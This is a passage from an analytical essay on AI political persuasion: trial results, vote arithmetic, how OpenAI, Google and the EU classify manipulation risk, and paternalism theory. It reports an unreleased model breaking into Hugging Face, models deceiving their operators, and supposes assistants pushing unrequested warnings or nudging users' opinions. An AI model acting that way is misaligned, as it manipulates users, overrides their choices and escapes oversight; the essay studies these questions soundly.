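A careful person might have responded as these participants did, so their response doesn't show that they were gullible. She is reading a stranger's messages about housing or immigration and can't know most of the figures in advance. If most of what the stranger tells her is true, she is right to give each claim some weight, even though some will mislead her. As Williams argues, people can also reason well from selected evidence and still go wrong, so it isn't a sign of foolishness that the Harris chatbot moved people towards Harris and the Trump chatbot moved people towards Trump.

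An AI system that made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation could probably have made as many for the opposite view, so a careful listener would treat the length of its list as very weak evidence of who is right. Yet the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The researchers can't tell whether people were counting arguments or whether a longer list was more likely to include one that mattered to them. If people were counting, they were treating quantity as quality, which is a problem for the critique. But they may have judged well if they were won over by a single argument.

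Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Their views still shifted, so knowing that someone wants to persuade you is not a complete defence, though it may have reduced the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Vigilance worked here as Mercier describes, but it may have kept out good information, because ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe.

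Together, the trials suggest that people are better at judging the source of a claim than at judging whether the claim is true. They are harder to persuade when they have a reason to distrust the source. Otherwise, true and false claims seem to persuade them about equally well, and whether they end up better informed depends mostly on who built the chatbot.

### How long the effects last

A month after the British trial, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the change in Americans' ratings of the candidates remained after more than a month. The share was about a quarter if they assumed that everyone who did not return for the second survey had gone back to their old opinion. At least half of the change in which candidate people said they would vote for remained.

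Lin and colleagues got these figures by checking how much of each person's immediate change remained later. This is more precise than comparing the two groups again, but it assumes that the conversation caused the change. They think this assumption is safe because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. When they compared the groups directly, the results were erratic. Nearly all of the effect on voting for Harris seemed to have lasted, but almost none of the effect on voting for Trump seemed to.

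The longest follow-up was in September 2026, when 2,782 people from the 2026 experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations from either AI or the canvassers. The effect of Working America's canvass in Ohio faded similarly.

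Some of the persuasion must have been real, because people who merely wanted to please the researchers would probably not have kept their new opinions for months. The fading does not show whether the persuasion was deserved, since people can forget a good argument or find out that a bad one was false. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether further conversations would sustain or increase the effect, which matters a great deal for Barnes's companion because it would talk to its user every day. The quiz suggests that an unreliable AI would lose influence over time, but that is no reason to assume the same of a reliable one.

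### From points to votes

A simple calculation shows what these effects could mean for an election:

votes changed = electorate × share who hold the conversation × effect × share of the effect that survives

Suppose 2% of an electorate of 1,000,000 people talk to a persuasive chatbot, the conversation raises a candidate's share among them by 5 percentage points, and 40% of that gain lasts until election day. The chatbot then changes 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 400 votes. If 30% of the electorate talks to it, it changes 6,000 votes.

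The experiments provide measured values for two of these assumed numbers, the size of the effect and the share of it that lasts. The pro-Harris chatbot had an effect of 2.1 points, and about half of it lasted. That would change roughly 210 votes if 2% of people have the conversation and 3,200 if 30% do. The Canadian chatbot for Poilievre had a larger effect, 7.2 points. Nobody has measured how long that effect lasted, but if 40% of it lasts, as assumed before, it would change about 580 votes at 2% and 8,600 at 30%.

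Suppose a candidate is behind by one percentage point, or 10,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two, so the campaign needs 5,000 of them. To get them, it would have to hold the conversation with about 47% of the electorate using the American figures, or 17% using the Canadian ones. A campaign could reach fewer people if it talked to them just before they voted, before much of the effect faded, though many voters have made up their minds by then. If its opponent had an equally good chatbot, the two would largely cancel out.

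The least certain number is the share of people who would have these conversations outside a trial. None of the trials measured it, because the researchers recruited and paid the participants. In the 2026 experiments they paid about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation in the first three took 14 minutes. In the 2025 trial, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. This is some evidence that people enjoy the conversations once they begin, but little evidence of how many would have started without pay. As Vargiu and Nai point out, voters outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot, and many other messages compete for their attention.

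Paying participants may also make the measured effect higher than it would be among the people a real campaign could attract. AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), and these people are probably less likely than most to discuss policy with a chatbot unless they are paid.

Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for political news. This is the nearest real figure for how many people AI persuasion might reach, but those people were looking for news, not debating with a candidate's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly use AI to text with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A campaign might struggle to attract even 2% of voters to its own chatbot, while the company behind a popular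 assistant might already reach 30%. Most conversations with that assistant would have nothing to do with the election, though, and a slight slant in its answers would probably move people less than an open argument does.

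## Whether persuasion qualifies as a catastrophic risk

A chatbot that moves a few thousand votes could decide a close election, but people disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe. AI companies and regulators have had to answer in writing, because they need rules for when a model is too dangerous to release. In April 2025, OpenAI took persuasion off its list of the most severe risks. The European Union added "harmful manipulation" to its own list that July, and Google added it to its own in September.

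### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it must do when it finds them. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

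OpenAI tracks an ability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, with the same resources or for the same cost.
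5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI says it removed persuasion because the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It does not go through the criteria one by one. It adds that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and mentions its support for technical standards and state laws that would help people trace where media came from.

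OpenAI's reasoning is about how severe the harm is and who can prevent it. OpenAI does not argue that listeners can look after themselves, or that treating persuasion as dangerous would insult them. Proponents of the paternalism critique can therefore cite OpenAI as agreeing with their conclusion, but not with their premises. Someone who thinks most people are easily fooled could also agree with OpenAI, as long as they expect the harm to fall short of catastrophic.

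OpenAI also keeps a second list, of abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons to this list but did not include persuasion. The list does include deception of particular people. One entry covers models that can carry out a long attack without human direction, including by "social engineering", or tricking people into giving away access or information. Another covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for example by deceiving the people who run them.

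OpenAI still restricts persuasion, even though it dropped the category. It prohibits the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, even by honest campaigners, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate political views. This is a problem for the critique's premise that calling persuasion catastrophic is what justifies exceptional measures. It is less clear how well the models comply. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 models in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored an average of 79% for following OpenAI's specification but did worse on avoiding political manipulation.

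In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says it did so because it had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and because another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists changes to monitoring, earlier safeguards and stricter rules for the later stages of training, but none that brings persuasion back. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet. Its *Path to Astra*, which classed Astra as Critical in September, still linked to the April 2025 update. Some press accounts are out of date. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*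 (2026) lists "harmful persuasion" among the framework's high-risk areas, which was true only of the first version.

OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One is human agency, and models are supposed to help users make their own decisions. Opponents of paternalism could welcome that, but it governs how a model should treat its user and has no bearing on which risks OpenAI counts as severe.

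### How persuasion does on OpenAI's criteria

Persuasion could also cause severe harm through public health, by a more direct route than the long one Barnes describes. Suppose a disease kills one in 500 unvaccinated people and almost no one who is vaccinated. If a campaign persuades a million people to refuse the vaccine, about 2,000 of them die, which is enough to meet OpenAI's threshold.

The campaign would need an enormous audience. Suppose one conversation raises a person's chance of refusing by 5 percentage points, roughly as much as a chatbot raised Mark Carney's share of the vote in the Canadian experiment. If 40% of that effect lasts until people have to decide, the lasting increase is 2 percentage points, so causing a million refusals would take conversations with 50 million people. It would take more if people are more careful about their health than about their vote, which they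 may be. A campaign would be very unlikely to reach that many people with its own chatbot, but the most popular assistants already do. So the harm is plausible and could be severe, though mainly if somebody misused or tampered with an assistant that much of the country relies on.

The severity criterion is less suited to political harm. A rigged election has no obvious death toll, and its cost in dollars is very hard to estimate. Even the permanent authoritarian rule that Barnes fears would count only through the deaths and economic losses it caused. OpenAI has good reason to use countable units, since almost any harm could meet a vague threshold. But a very large political harm could fail this test because it is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

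OpenAI's criterion requires measurements that track the potential for severe harm. Researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of conversations, but a nine-point shift in someone's view of housing policy, recorded minutes after a chat with a stranger, is weak evidence about whether a trusted assistant could talk a million people out of a vaccine. I think persuasion currently fails this criterion more clearly than the others, though better experiments could change that.

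Persuasion arguably counts as a net new danger under OpenAI's wording, which covers outcomes that were previously out of reach for a given group or budget. Propagandists brought dictators to power long before 2021, and rumours have put people off vaccines for as long as vaccines have existed, but a small group in 2021 could not hold a private, well-informed conversation with each of 50 million people.

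### Whether persuasion can be undone

The last criterion has caused the most direct dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects to OpenAI's decision, arguing that persuasion may be impossible to undo once it has begun. If he is right, persuasion could count as irremediable even though it works slowly.

The objection is weak when applied to ordinary opinions. In the 2026 experiments, most of AI's effect on people's views disappeared within months, without anybody trying to reverse it. Conversations with GPT-4 also weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, so people can lose even a firmly held false belief.

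The case for treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk is stronger when it rests on what people do while they are persuaded. A country might vote narrowly to leave an alliance, and by the following spring enough voters might regret it to have changed the result, but their regret would not restore the alliance. Nor would regret undo starting a war or electing a leader who then abolishes elections. OpenAI's criterion concerns the outcome and its harms, so a belief that fades in months can still meet it if someone acts on the belief in the meantime.

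Unlike a plague, persuasion could also keep people from recognising the harm. A sufficiently persuasive system might convince the voters, journalists and regulators who would have to correct the problem that nothing has gone wrong. This would be very serious, but it requires much more than the trials have found. The system would have to reach most of the people able to raise the alarm and keep them persuaded despite counterarguments from rival systems and sceptical humans. That is easier to imagine if one company or government controls nearly all the persuasive AI, or if groups seal themselves off as Barnes describes. Nobody has tested whether months of repeated conversation can sustain a change of opinion, so the evidence that effects fade doesn't rule out lasting persuasion.

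Mowshowitz's objection is therefore a good reason not to dismiss persuasion merely because the effects of a single conversation wear off, but a weaker reason to list it as a catastrophic risk now. A company has to weigh the possibility that a harm would be permanent against how likely the harm is. Otherwise it could justify almost any precaution by imagining a bad enough outcome.

### Google's level for harmful manipulation

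Google builds its framework around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

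The version of April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps most of that wording and adds that the changes must happen over the course of interactions with the model and must be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, much like OpenAI's requirement that a risk be net new. The entry gives no number of deaths or dollars. Google also labels the level "exploratory", calls research on the subject "nascent" and warns that it may change its assessment substantially. (The laboratory has run experiments on manipulation alongside this work.)

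Google recommends the same protection against theft for a model at this level as for one that could help people carry out serious chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It doesn't recommend stronger protection because, it says, manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The second reason comes close to the critique's premise that people can assess arguments for themselves, but Google doesn't say which defences it means, and it could mean fact-checkers or the press as much as individual judgement.

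OpenAI and Google may not disagree much about the facts. Under OpenAI's criteria, a slow harm that people can remedy does not qualify. Google lets it qualify but treats its slowness as a reason for lighter precautions. A proponent of the critique might find Google's approach more threatening because it still lets persuasion qualify, but the precautions apply to Google's own models, and include training a model to refuse some requests, monitoring its use and verifying who its users are. Monitoring could make people less willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, but none of these measures stops a citizen from publishing an argument elsewhere.

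Google also decides for itself whether a model has reached the level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, welcomes the changes overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. That matters more for manipulation than for most risks, because the terms "high stakes contexts" and "substantially" are so open to interpretation.

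### The European Union's systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose a "systemic risk", and a voluntary code gives them a way to comply. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. The Act separately bans some manipulative techniques.

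The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model will enable a "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A model could therefore pose this risk by misleading a handful of ministers or generals, even if it had no effect on the public. Evidence that voters are hard to persuade would not rule that out. Google's phrase "high stakes contexts" might cover the same people, though not explicitly.

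The means the Code lists are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. A critic of paternalism could fairly object to including persuasion, because the definition might then cover a chatbot that changes millions of minds with good arguments. But the word "distortion" suggests a narrower reading, and the definition gives particular attention to influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect. The Code also names freedom of expression and information among the things a model might endanger, so a company that made its model refuse political argument would arguably have to consider the harm to those freedoms too.

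The Act defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the European market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to such things as public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so undermining an election can qualify without an estimate of deaths or financial losses. Under the Code, speed and irreversibility are only "contributing characteristics", and a risk can lack both and still be systemic. Manipulation would therefore stay on the European list even if Mowshowitz lost the argument about whether persuasion can be undone.

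The lower bar comes with milder consequences. Companies have to assess the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and report to the EU's AI Office. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires these efforts to be proportionate to the risk. It also invokes the precautionary principle where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment, and persuasion fits that description well. Companies therefore can't use thin evidence as a reason to skip the assessment, but they still have to work out what to look for. A taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

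Google and the Code's drafters both seem to assume a deliberate manipulator. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, and the Code's phrase "strategic distortion" suggests that someone has a strategy. Burtell and Woodside's scenario of training for profit involves no such person, so a company could check carefully for propagandists and still miss it.

The European rules also have a gap in the models they cover. A systemic risk has to be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it. That makes sense for dangers that only the most capable models pose, but persuasion may not be one of them, given how well the small, freely available model did in the British trial. A campaign using a model like that would probably fall outside the Code's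 safety chapter.

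## When protecting people from persuasion is paternalistic

A government might decide that voluntary codes are too weak and bar companies from offering chatbots that argue about tax. A voter who had spent an evening with such a chatbot might complain that she had wanted to hear its arguments and that nobody had asked whether she needed protecting. Premise 3 of the critique is the general form of her complaint, that treating people as if they cannot judge arguments denies them the standing of competent adults. Whether the complaint is fair depends largely on why the government acted.

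### Dworkin's conditions and the soft exception

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it; and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

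The voter never consented to the ban, as she would have to a filter she switched on herself, which is one of Barnes's proposals. It is less obvious that the ban interferes with her, since it restricts the company and leaves her free to think what she likes. Dworkin calls this kind of case impure paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. He still counts it as paternalistic because smokers who know the risks have accepted them. The chatbot ban likewise takes away something the voter had chosen to hear.

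The word "only" in the last condition is a bigger problem, because people usually support a law for several reasons. One minister might want to stop voters being fooled about their own interests, while another wants to keep a foreign company out of the election. Dworkin asks whether the condition is too strict but doesn't decide. A critic who calls a policy paternalistic therefore needs evidence about its supporters' reasons as well as its effects.

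Soft paternalism is much easier to defend than hard paternalism. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because nobody there speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view, arguing that when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice they go on to make.

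*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes the soft view as allowing interference only with actions that people did not choose in a "substantially voluntary" way. If the chatbot invented its figures, a soft paternalist could tell the voter so, but he could not interfere further if she still wanted lower taxes. The case is harder if the figures were true but one-sided. The man on the bridge lacks one decisive fact, and the people holding him back can see the damage, whereas nobody has all the evidence about tax. If missing evidence were enough to make an opinion involuntary, soft paternalists could interfere with almost every political opinion, and would need an official to decide which evidence mattered. In politics, much of the argument would be about how voluntary a choice must be to count as "substantially voluntary".

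Dworkin also distinguishes between people's aims and their means of achieving them. A weak paternalist corrects mistakes about the means but leaves the aims alone. He could step in if the voter wants to help the poor and wrongly believes that a particular tax cut would do so, but not if the conversation has made her care more about economic growth and less about equality. An evening's argument could easily both mislead her about the tax cut and change her aims, and she might struggle to separate the two effects herself.

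### What is insulting about it

Paternalism can be objectionable even when it works. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, thinks the wrong is in substituting your own judgement for another person's on a matter that is hers to decide. *Identity Threat* illustrates this with two characters, Tina and Ursula. Tina thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing what and where to study, and tilts Ursula's decision towards the option Tina prefers. Ursula may well agree that Tina knows more about education, but she can still resent what Tina did, because that knowledge doesn't entitle Tina to guide Ursula's life.

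On this view, premise 3 could be true even if people are bad at judging arguments. Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments hardly noticed when their partner made false claims, which counts against premise 2. But Ursula still has the right to choose a university, even if she is bad at choosing one.

Some paternalistic acts can also be worse than others. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017), Cholbi ranks them partly by how they affect the powers that make someone a rational agent. By a standard like this, correcting one of the chatbot's figures would presumably be a much smaller wrong than keeping the whole argument from the voter, because she would still do nearly all of the reasoning herself.

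Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, argues that paternalism is wrong because it involves judging that someone is not competent to look after her own interests. He thinks a state that acts on such a judgement treats her as less than an equal. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues, against Quong, that the state does not diminish anyone's moral status if its negative judgement is justified. It also argues that the state's distance from its citizens is an advantage, since a general law is less likely to stigmatise people than a neighbour who interferes because of what he knows about them. A seat belt law, for example, doesn't imply that any particular driver is careless. The article does accept that paternalistic policies may be a reason to worry about policymakers' contempt for citizens.

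The experiments support a modest negative judgement, that people talking to a well-informed stranger can't tell which of the stranger's dozens of claims are false. That would probably be true of officials too. The experiments don't show that officials are better at judging arguments than the people they want to protect.

### Principles that protect listeners

In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a limit on the reasons a state may give for restricting speech, which he called the Millian principle, after John Stuart Mill. Under this principle, a state can't justify a legal restriction, even in part, by citing the harm people suffer when speech leads them to false beliefs, or the harm that follows when speech convinces people that a harmful act is worth doing.

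As Godfrey-Smith (2026) explains in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, Scanlon argued that a state should have only the powers that citizens could accept while still seeing themselves as autonomous, and autonomous people must regard themselves as "sovereign" in deciding what to believe. They know they will make mistakes and never have all the information they need, but they would not let the state prevent those mistakes by controlling what other people may tell them. The state can still punish harmful acts and stop a speaker from blocking traffic.

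Scanlon would also let the state ban the publication of a recipe for home-made nerve gas, because a recipe gives people the means to do harm rather than a reason to do it. Godfrey-Smith finds it telling that Scanlon had to word his principle carefully to get this result. The same distinction could explain why someone would want AI companies to block help with biological weapons but object to their blocking persuasion. Instructions for making a pathogen add to what a person can do, while someone who hears a model argue for a policy still decides whether the argument is any good.

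The legal scholar David Strauss found a similar rule across US Supreme Court decisions. In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991), he called it the "persuasion principle" and based it on autonomy. According to Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech*, it forbids the government to restrict speech out of fear that the speech will persuade people to do something harmful, hateful or illegal.

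Neither principle depends on who is speaking. Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, explains that he had been thinking of the autonomy of audiences, not speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* accordingly presents his 1972 theory as a limit on the laws a state may make and not as a right. Consider a government that pulps the books of a long-dead author because readers might find them convincing. It may not violate any right of the author's, but it does wrong the readers. A chatbot without rights is in much the same position as the dead author. Scientific American's point that the First Amendment need not automatically protect what a machine produces is therefore no answer to this objection, because the voter is the one with the complaint. (American courts have also considered the rights of listeners.)

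Scanlon soon concluded that his principle was too broad. Deceptive advertising harms people by giving them false beliefs, so the principle seemed to rule out laws against it. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he treated free expression as a way of protecting several interests. Participants have an interest in expressing themselves, audiences in getting information and opinions, and bystanders in living in a society where other people can do both. A law against false advertising can be acceptable if it doesn't threaten these interests. He pointed out that people can check commercial claims fairly objectively, and that governments are less partisan about competing firms than about competing political or religious views.

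In 2011 Scanlon included what he called a rant, headed "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?", because he thought people used the word for too many different things. But he still believed that governments may not restrict political speech on the ground that it will give citizens false beliefs about important political questions. He argued that people have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and that a government with this power would clearly threaten that interest.

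Applied to AI, Scanlon's later view would allow a law against a chatbot that lies about the mattress it is selling. A law against a chatbot that argues for tax cuts would be much harder to justify, even if many of its claims were false, because the government deciding which claims were false would have its own tax policy to defend. Scanlon's view could also allow a limit on how many messages one campaign's software may send, because he thinks audiences may be better able to decide what to think if they are free from "noise". The reason for the limit would have to be the volume of messages, not the danger that voters would agree with them.

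Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon gave up too much. He defends a version of Scanlon's 1972 idea without its ambitious theory of rational agency, and applies it to institutional rules and social norms as well as laws. That could make it relevant to an AI company deciding which political arguments its model may give, whereas Strauss's principle only concerns wrongs by the government. Godfrey-Smith opposes any coercive treatment of honest error, because everyone is "groping forward" on difficult questions. He finds deliberate lies a harder case. When asked whether he would let governments ban them if insincerity could be reliably detected, he said perhaps, because lies damage the trust that makes open discussion worth protecting. In practice he thinks a ban would be a bad idea, since insincerity in politics is hard to detect and the people judging it would often have interests of their own.

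AI makes it harder to distinguish lies from errors. A language model that invents a statistic may not be insincere in any ordinary sense. The campaign that deployed the model might not know the statistic was invented but might know that the model invents things, in which case the campaign would be closer to being reckless than to lying.

Strauss also allows exceptions to the persuasion principle when the consequences of following it would be too severe. This makes the principle harder to use against warnings about AI persuasion, which concern exceptionally severe consequences. If AI persuasion could bring about permanent authoritarian rule, the exception might well apply. The principle doesn't settle whether AI persuasion could do this, so a proponent of the critique still needs evidence about how large the danger is.

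### Protecting everyone else

Supporters of a restriction can reply that they are trying to protect people other than the listener. A drink-driving law is mainly for the people a drunk driver might hit, and a law against campaign chatbots could be for everyone who lives under the elected government. A voter's neighbour may never have spoken to a chatbot, but he will pay any taxes the winning candidate introduces. If the law is meant to protect him, or the election as a shared institution, it doesn't meet Dworkin's last condition and so isn't paternalistic.

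This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism as Dworkin defines it. It does not overcome the principles of Scanlon and Strauss, because neither is limited to harm that listeners do to themselves. If a chatbot persuades someone to refuse a vaccine and she then infects her grandfather, he is harmed because speech convinced her that refusing was worthwhile. The Millian principle does not let the state restrict the chatbot because of that harm. Scanlon's later view takes bystanders into account and so is more open to this answer, but he still rejects false beliefs as grounds for restricting political speech, of which election speech is the clearest example.

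Opponents can also say that the restriction still insults voters, even if it is meant to protect their neighbours. A chatbot's arguments can damage an election only if voters accept them, whereas a drunk driver injures pedestrians whatever they think of him. An official who wants to stop voters from hearing the arguments therefore seems to assume that they will judge badly.

Shiffrin's account gives this rejoinder some support. She holds that paternalism doesn't have to aim at the person's own good. It is enough to substitute one's own judgement for another person's on a matter within that person's legitimate control, and how someone votes is surely such a matter. Quong's account is less helpful because it concerns people's ability to look after their own interests. Quong could agree that the official was disrespectful without calling him paternalistic.

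The rejoinder is convincing when the official's real objection is to where the arguments lead. If he thinks that the chatbot's case for tax cuts is honest and reasonable but will put the wrong party in power, he is overruling the voters. The rejoinder is much less convincing when the chatbot makes up evidence that nobody could check in an evening. The official can admit that it would have fooled him too, so his objection doesn't imply that voters are stupid, just as a law against counterfeit money doesn't imply that shopkeepers are. And if he shares McKenna's worry that a handful of companies could supply most of the arguments a country hears, he can believe that voters reason well from the arguments they get and still want them to hear from more sources.

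Shared institutions also have procedures that limit what people hear, and few people feel insulted by them. Courts, for example, keep some kinds of evidence from jurors. Godfrey-Smith suggests that trials and elections might both need fixed rules about what people may say and when, and points out that people can usually say the same things elsewhere. A ban on campaign chatbots for the last two days before a vote would be one such rule. A permanent ban would be much harder to defend this way, because voters would have no other time to hear the arguments.

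### Warnings and unwelcome reasons

Barnes did not override anyone's choices by writing that AI companions might become very persuasive. In a framework developed with Ben Kerr, Godfrey-Smith understands interference as attempted coercion or constraint, so politely arguing that someone is making a mistake doesn't count. A warning about AI persuasion is such an argument, and readers can reject it. Someone who trusts citizens to weigh a chatbot's case for tax cuts should also trust them to weigh a researcher's warning about chatbots.

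Premise 3 is about acting on a low opinion of people's judgement, so it does not apply to someone who only publishes a warning. A company's decision to classify persuasion as a severe risk comes closer to such action, because it can lead to limits on what a model will do for its users.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the word paternalism more broadly. They defend "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards their own goals by changing how their choices are presented. They call such a change a nudge if it forbids nothing and doesn't significantly alter anyone's economic incentives. Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as nudges, so in this sense a notice on a political chatbot could be paternalistic even though the user can ignore it. This broader meaning makes the charge of paternalism easier to prove but less serious, since the user loses no options.

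A warning can be disrespectful even if it only gives someone good reasons. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons is paternalistic when the speaker does so because he distrusts the listener's ability to recognise or weigh them, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on a decision that belongs to her. Philosophers have often assumed that merely giving someone good reasons cannot be paternalistic.

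For instance, a woman tells her brother that she has accepted a job abroad. That night he sends her a long message about rents, visas and their ageing parents. Everything in it is true, and she had obviously thought of all of it before accepting. She has good reason to be annoyed, even though he hasn't deceived or threatened her.

By Tsai's standard, a magazine article about the dangers of AI persuasion is rarely objectionable, because it does not intrude on anyone in particular. A notice that the chatbot has instructions to argue for lower taxes also seems harmless, since it gives the user a fact she might have no other way to learn. A reminder every few minutes of how easily people are misled would be more like the brother's message.

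Ryan Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons isn't always respectful, but disagrees about why. He thinks objectionable persuasion is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will, whereas he takes Tsai to hold that it is wrong because it undermines the value of her life. Davis seems to have no complaint against the brother if his sister is happy to go through the arguments again, even if the brother has little trust in her judgement, but the brother's high opinion of her doesn't excuse him if he continues after she has asked him to stop.

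Davis's test is easier to apply than Tsai's because people can say what they want to hear, whereas distrust is easy to hide. It is less useful when nobody has said what they want to hear, as is usual when someone warns the public. Keeping quiet can also be disrespectful. Galley (2026) holds in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that trying to change people's minds on moral matters by giving them reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. We might feel insulted if a friend stopped arguing with us because she thought we were beyond help.

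### When an AI argues for the user's own good

These accounts also apply to the AI systems themselves. Say a man asks an assistant to compare two motorcycles. It compares them and then, without being asked, gives him accident figures and several good reasons to buy a car. The assistant hasn't stopped him from buying a motorcycle, so Dworkin's first condition isn't met.

Tsai's account is harder to apply because it depends on a motive, and an AI system may not have one. McKenna faces a similar problem with the idea that persuasion must be intentional, and he responds by treating the people who provide the technology as the persuaders. The company might have added the safety advice because it doesn't trust its customers to think about accidents, which would fit Tsai's description. It might also fear a lawsuit, or have found that most customers want the figures. The user sees the same paragraph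 whatever the reason and will probably judge it by its tone.

It also matters how much the assistant knows about him. If it gives the same two sentences to everyone who asks about motorcycles, he has little reason to take them personally. But if it remembers that he has ridden for twenty years and has already said he accepts the risk, bringing up the accident figures again would be much more like what the brother does. The assistant could just as well use its memory to be more considerate, by leaving out the reasons he has already weighed.

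On Davis's view, the important question is whether the assistant stops when the user asks it to. If it does, it has probably done him little wrong. But if it kept working its reasons into later conversations about insurance or holidays, it would be acting against his will, even if everything it told him was true and he ended up safer.

An assistant might also try to improve what a user believes. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry to benefit that inquiry. A student who asks for the best case for abolishing inheritance tax might get four rebuttals along with it. She may have needed them, but she may have wanted to understand the case properly before hearing the objections, and the assistant has made that decision for her. It could have mentioned that there are serious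 objections and offered to explain them. That would give her the information a soft paternalist thinks she should have and let her decide when to hear the rest.

Opponents of paternalism therefore have reason to object to some AI persuasion, and not only to restrictions on it. A company could train its assistant to nudge a hundred million people towards opinions it considers healthier or more moderate, using only sound arguments and acting only for their own good. It would be trying to do for its users what Tina did for Ursula. Users could leave, unlike citizens subject to a ban, but leaving would help less if other assistants did the same. The company would also be harder to argue with than a brother, because users' replies would be unlikely to change its policy. A rule requiring assistants to stop offering unrequested arguments when a user asks them to would restrict persuasion, but at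 the listener's own request.

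## Telling rational persuasion from manipulation

The main reply to the paternalism critique is that someone can oppose manipulation out of respect for people's judgement. A customer who complains that a grocer has tampered with his scales isn't admitting that she can't read them. Similarly, someone can believe that most people weigh arguments well and still warn about chatbots that interfere with their judgement by lying or playing on their loneliness.

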